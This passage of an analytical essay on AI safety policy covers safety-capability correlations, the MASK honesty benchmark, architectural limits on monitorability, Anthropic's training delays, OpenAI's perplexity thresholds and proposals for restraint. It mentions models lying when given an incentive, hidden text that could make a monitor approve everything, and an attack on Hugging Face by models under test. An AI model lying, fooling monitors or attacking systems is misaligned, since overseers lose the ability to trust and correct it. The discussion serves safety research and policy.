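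The two rows on calibration show that apparent safety progress depends on the measure used. The Brier score improves steadily with every stronger model, while calibration measured separately improves little.

A funder can infer from a high correlation that a score will probably rise as models improve, whether or not anyone does safety work. But the correlation doesn't show that every method of raising the score speeds up AI development. For example, a filter that blocks common misconceptions might raise a model's truthfulness score without improving its reasoning. The correlations also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and developers can change them by training directly for a particular result.

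A strong negative correlation between a safety property and capability suggests that the property will get worse as models improve unless somebody works on it. Monitorability may now be one of these properties, since OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Later work produced a better measure of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's own belief, so sincere mistakes don't count. Larger models gave more accurate answers but were not more honest. This finding supports the distinction Hendrycks and Mazeika drew, and the benchmark gives researchers a score they can't raise just by teaching the model more facts.

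### Four limits

Of the four current weaknesses to which we can apply the test, only the limit on hidden computation is clearly architectural. Models' poor long-term memory may come from their training as much as from their design. Without replacing the transformer, developers have reduced factual errors and weakness to adversarial inputs, which are prompts or documents designed to make a model misbehave, such as jailbreaks.

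| Limit | What removing it does for capabilities | What removing it does for safety | How sure this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden computation | Models do more reasoning without writing, which can make answers faster and cheaper | Overseers lose much of the text they monitor, though safety researchers may get stronger assistants | Theory and OpenAI's results support the loss of monitorability, but nobody has measured the net effect |
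| Long-term memory | Models can follow projects for months and learn a job by doing it | Safety researchers get more useful agents, but a model can change after its safety tests | The capability gain is likely, and the effect on safety could go either way |
| Factual unreliability | Models become more useful for almost any kind of work | Research assistants make fewer mistakes but don't necessarily become more honest | The link with general ability is well supported, and the added safety is probably small |
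| Weakness to adversarial inputs | Reasoning hardly improves, but companies can sell agents for more sensitive work | Criminals find models harder to misuse, and monitors become harder to fool | The weak link with general ability has some support, but nobody has measured the commercial effect |

Weakness to adversarial inputs is the best of the four to remove. A monitor that reads another model's work is little use if a sentence hidden in that work can make it approve everything. Removing the weakness would also help capability research, because companies hold back agents that strangers can hijack, and a reliable defence would let them sell more agents and invest the proceeds. But that effect is indirect, and the safety benefit is large enough that the project would probably pass the test.

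The case for keeping a limit is clearest for hidden computation, because removing that limit directly improves performance and deprives overseers of a monitoring method that nothing else can yet replace.

Factual errors need little attention from safety researchers. Customers notice them and companies pay to reduce them, so both x and d are small for an outside project. Work on honesty is different because a customer may never discover that a model had the correct information but gave a different answer.

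Long-term memory is the hardest case, and the answer depends heavily on the remedy. A model that keeps written notes can work on a long project while overseers read, correct or delete the notes. Opaque memory, which stores internal numbers instead of text, might work better, but no overseer could follow it. The two remedies might give safety researchers equally good assistants but still have very different values in the test. A funder could therefore support better notes but not opaque memory.

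### Anthropic's two delays

Whole companies can apply the same principle by deciding when to train a model and what staff may use it for. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed principles for a law and announced what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

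Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei writes that the company wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

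Safety research continues while Anthropic delays pretraining its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is still doing small-scale research and development. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and it is moving more than 100 others. In the pace model, this lowers v and raises s. Safety researchers will get the next model at least six weeks later, but they keep the current models and gain many new colleagues.

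The other measure is a trial in which Anthropic, after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will still use the model for security and safety research during the wait, once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of about 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and lets the responsible agency extend it.

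How much this slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose capabilities research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one. During a wait of w days, the researchers carry on with the old model and get through w/g days' worth of work at the new speed. The wait therefore costs them

w × (1 − 1/g) days.

| Speed with the new model (g) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
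|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |
| 5 times | 11.2 days lost | 48 days lost | 72 days lost |

The rule has little effect while each model is only slightly better at research than the one before. It has a much larger effect once models greatly speed up the development of their successors, which is when extra time to study them would be most valuable. If a model could design and train its successor almost instantly, a 14-day wait would still limit the company to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four.

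The exemption gives safety researchers a head start with each new model. Without it, the wait would also slow safety research, and the benefit of waiting would depend much more on what people could do without the new model.

Enforcing the exemption is harder. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities or safety work. Some projects could reasonably count as either. Anthropic is revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, but such revisions could also make a model more capable. If its researchers used a new model for this work on the first day, they might get around the wait without breaking the rule.

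Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check what staff used the new model for during the 14 days. It would help if Anthropic told the evaluators in advance which projects it considered exempt, and if they could compare each project's effect on safety tests with its effect on general ability, as Ren and colleagues did for benchmarks.

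Outsiders can't easily check the six-week delay either, because they never saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches notes, and won't see pretraining begin. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches believes that the company did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The article also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

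A six-week delay is a large sacrifice if Anthropic's lead is small. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Investors apparently weren't worried. WPXI reports that the shares closed almost 16% higher that day, although Tech Trenches notes that some index funds had to buy them at the close.

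Anthropic as a whole also speeds up the entire field by being ahead, as Amodei accepts. He calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices help it attract staff and rivals then copy those practices. He accepts that this works better if Anthropic leads. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei admits. A delay that ends Anthropic's lead might therefore reduce its effect on the field's speed more than it reduces its influence on safety practices.

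### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They say the criteria for the first threshold should focus on monitorability.

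Like Pachocki, Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which they call the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ. To calculate it, a developer gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

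According to Webtekno, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect the gains from techniques such as chain of thought.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which alone makes their perplexity figures misleading. Suppose two models each assign a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ to the same short passage, so they predict it equally well. If one company's software divides the passage into 50 tokens and the other's divides it into 25, the first model has a perplexity of 2², or 4, and the second has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. Companies could correct for this by counting characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to use the same test text, and that text would have to be absent from all their models' training data.

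DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an underlying model, so a threshold based only on that model's perplexity would count them as equally capable, although R1 scores 6.6 points higher on Epoch's index. Altman and Brockman say developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would help detect such differences.

Perplexity misses the gains from written reasoning, but that may matter less for the first threshold, because OpenAI's researchers linked lower perplexity to greater ability without a chain of thought. Perplexity could therefore give early warning that monitoring is about to become harder, even if it is a poor measure of a model's overall ability.

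OpenAI has begun publishing its own perplexity figures over time. Webtekno notes that they come from tests on the company's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Private code is less likely to be in the model's training data. A neutral organisation could keep that benefit without requiring everyone to trust OpenAI, by holding a secret set of texts and testing every company's models on it.

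The proposal leaves most practical questions open. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants a law letting public agencies block training or deployment. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

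Altman and Brockman don't say whether safety researchers could work with models above a threshold. An exemption for them would be riskier than the one in Anthropic's 14-day rule, which applies to a model that already exists. Under that rule, safety researchers can study the model while capabilities researchers wait. If a threshold is meant to prevent anyone from training a model above it, exempting safety research would allow the dangerous model to exist. Keeping a model away from customers doesn't make it harmless, since the attack on Hugging Face came from models in a test. Without an exemption, safety researchers would have to work out how to monitor models above the threshold by studying models below it.

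Both companies also want protection from less careful competitors. OpenAI writes that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Business Standard notes that there is still no agreed measure of when a model becomes too capable and no common way to decide whether a model can safely help train its successor.

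### What restraint has to allow

Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of restraint is to give people time for alignment research, including research done by AI systems, so any system of restraint has to allow that research as well as approve stronger models. Automated alignment research would need capable models and enough computing power to run them. An inspector who found a large data centre running at full capacity would therefore have to work out whether it was being used for alignment or capability research.

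Some advocates of restraint would stop nearly all AI research, because they doubt that alignment research on today's kind of AI can succeed or fear that it would lead to breakthroughs in capabilities. A few want to use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve alignment later. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade if it depends on altering biological brains, and he thinks an international halt probably wouldn't last that long. He accepts that a complete halt might still be worthwhile at first if the danger were extreme and anything else proved too complicated.

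Within one country, a regulator could allow safety research and approve new models without much disruption, because each company would submit evidence of its models' safety to a neutral body that kept it secret from competitors. Rival countries would find this much harder, because each would expect the other's inspectors to pass on what they learned about its methods. The stolen methods could then help secret projects and shorten how long restraint could safely last. Carlsmith thinks sharing safety research may be more manageable, since countries wouldn't have to share all of it if each could prove its own models were safe. An international agreement might therefore spare safety research years before it had a workable way to approve stronger models.

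### Whether rivals would wait

Countries developing AI may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by rushing whatever the other does, though many people assume they are. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence and its rival doesn't, and 60% if the rival builds it first. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is a compromise between what the two countries want.

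To compare the choices, let extinction be worth 0, survival under your country's lead 1, survival under the rival's lead 0.5, and survival under a compromise 0.75. If both countries rush, assume that each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country waits | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Your country rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35 |

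Your country does best by matching its rival's choice to wait or rush. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. With these values, your country does better by waiting if it thinks the chance that the rival will wait is above about 46%. Inspections and shared standards could raise its estimate of that chance without changing anyone's goals. A leader who announces that the rival is certain to cheat could lower the estimate and help start the race.

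The result depends on how bad each country thinks the other's victory would be. If your country considered survival under the rival worthless, a compromise would be worth 0.5. Waiting alongside the rival would then be worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 for rushing, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Carlsmith also warns that a government may rush regardless of what others do if it doesn't believe in the danger, in which case neither game describes the situation.

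A single company can still restrain itself while it is ahead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. But the size of the lead limits how much time the company gains, and if every company races to build a lead to burn later, none may have much of one. A company could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone else. It could then spend more of its resources on safety, but the companies still racing would be as dangerous as before unless they used the research.

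### Less careful rivals and concentrated power

Restraint may benefit those who don't practice it. If democratic countries regulate AI and authoritarian ones don't, the democracies could lose their lead, and an authoritarian government might gain lasting military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks that people concerned with AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. A rule that froze every country in its current position would avoid the trade-off in principle, but he expects that in practice many forms of restraint would reduce the leader's advantage.

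He worries most that restraint will concentrate power. A national regulator can approve AI models without controlling any, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. No comparable neutral body exists internationally. Governments might therefore merge AI development into one project, or rely on one country powerful enough to force the others to comply. Either arrangement could give a small group control of the world's most capable AI.

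Enforcing restrictions on ideas as well as chips would add to this danger. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but checking that nobody is secretly improving algorithms would require very intrusive surveillance. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He also points out that an unrestrained race could concentrate power in one company or government, and that a slowdown gives people more time to build safeguards against that.

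Architectural limits may be somewhat easier to regulate than algorithms. A cap on opaque serial depth, for instance, would require inspectors to check one property of the largest models instead of every new algorithm researchers think of. It would leave companies free to compete in other ways, and no single project would need to control the technology. But regulators would still have to agree on how to measure that depth.

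### Restricting only the most dangerous abilities

Governments could restrict the particular abilities that make AI dangerous instead of holding back AI in general. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes this as an alternative to plans to place all frontier AI development under one international project. The author presents it as a work in progress.

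The most worrying ability, in this view, is automating AI research and development. Once AI can do all of that work, progress may be so fast that systems quickly go from easy to very difficult to control. A small lead could also become decisive power over everyone else. The international project would therefore have a monopoly only on models that both exceed a high threshold of computing power and are intended to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

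Forethought describes two ways to enforce this. Governments could require permission for every training run above the threshold, and grant it to trusted companies that accept oversight. Or they could let companies train large models without permission but make it illegal to produce one that significantly improves the automation of AI research. The second option would be less restrictive but riskier. Few companies can afford such large runs, so inspectors could test the models repeatedly during training or even work inside the companies. Penalties for violations could include prison.

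Governments would also pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change. Forethought's examples include systems that forecast events, analyse policies and find agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy systems that reach a certain standard. Companies might accept these restrictions more readily than a general ban, because they could still sell advanced products. Other countries would have less reason to race if they could use the products too.

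The proposal requires separating abilities that tend to develop together. A model that is very good at programming and mathematics is already much of the way to doing AI research. Forethought acknowledges that someone might retrain a permitted model to give it a prohibited ability, and that the rules might miss something dangerous. A commenter on the article doubts that anyone could clearly define which AI systems can do this research. The author expects companies to comply even without a precise definition, as they do with laws against financial fraud.

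Rules against automating AI research could also stop much of the automated alignment research. The agents in Anthropic's August study were doing ordinary machine-learning research with a safety goal, and a model that can find ways to train honesty can probably find ways to train programming ability. Under Forethought's plan, the international project could still use such models for safety, but independent researchers and companies might not be allowed to build them. Governments could let outside safety researchers use the project's models under supervision, with records of every experiment. That would preserve more safety research, but would leave one organisation in control of the strongest research models and access to them.
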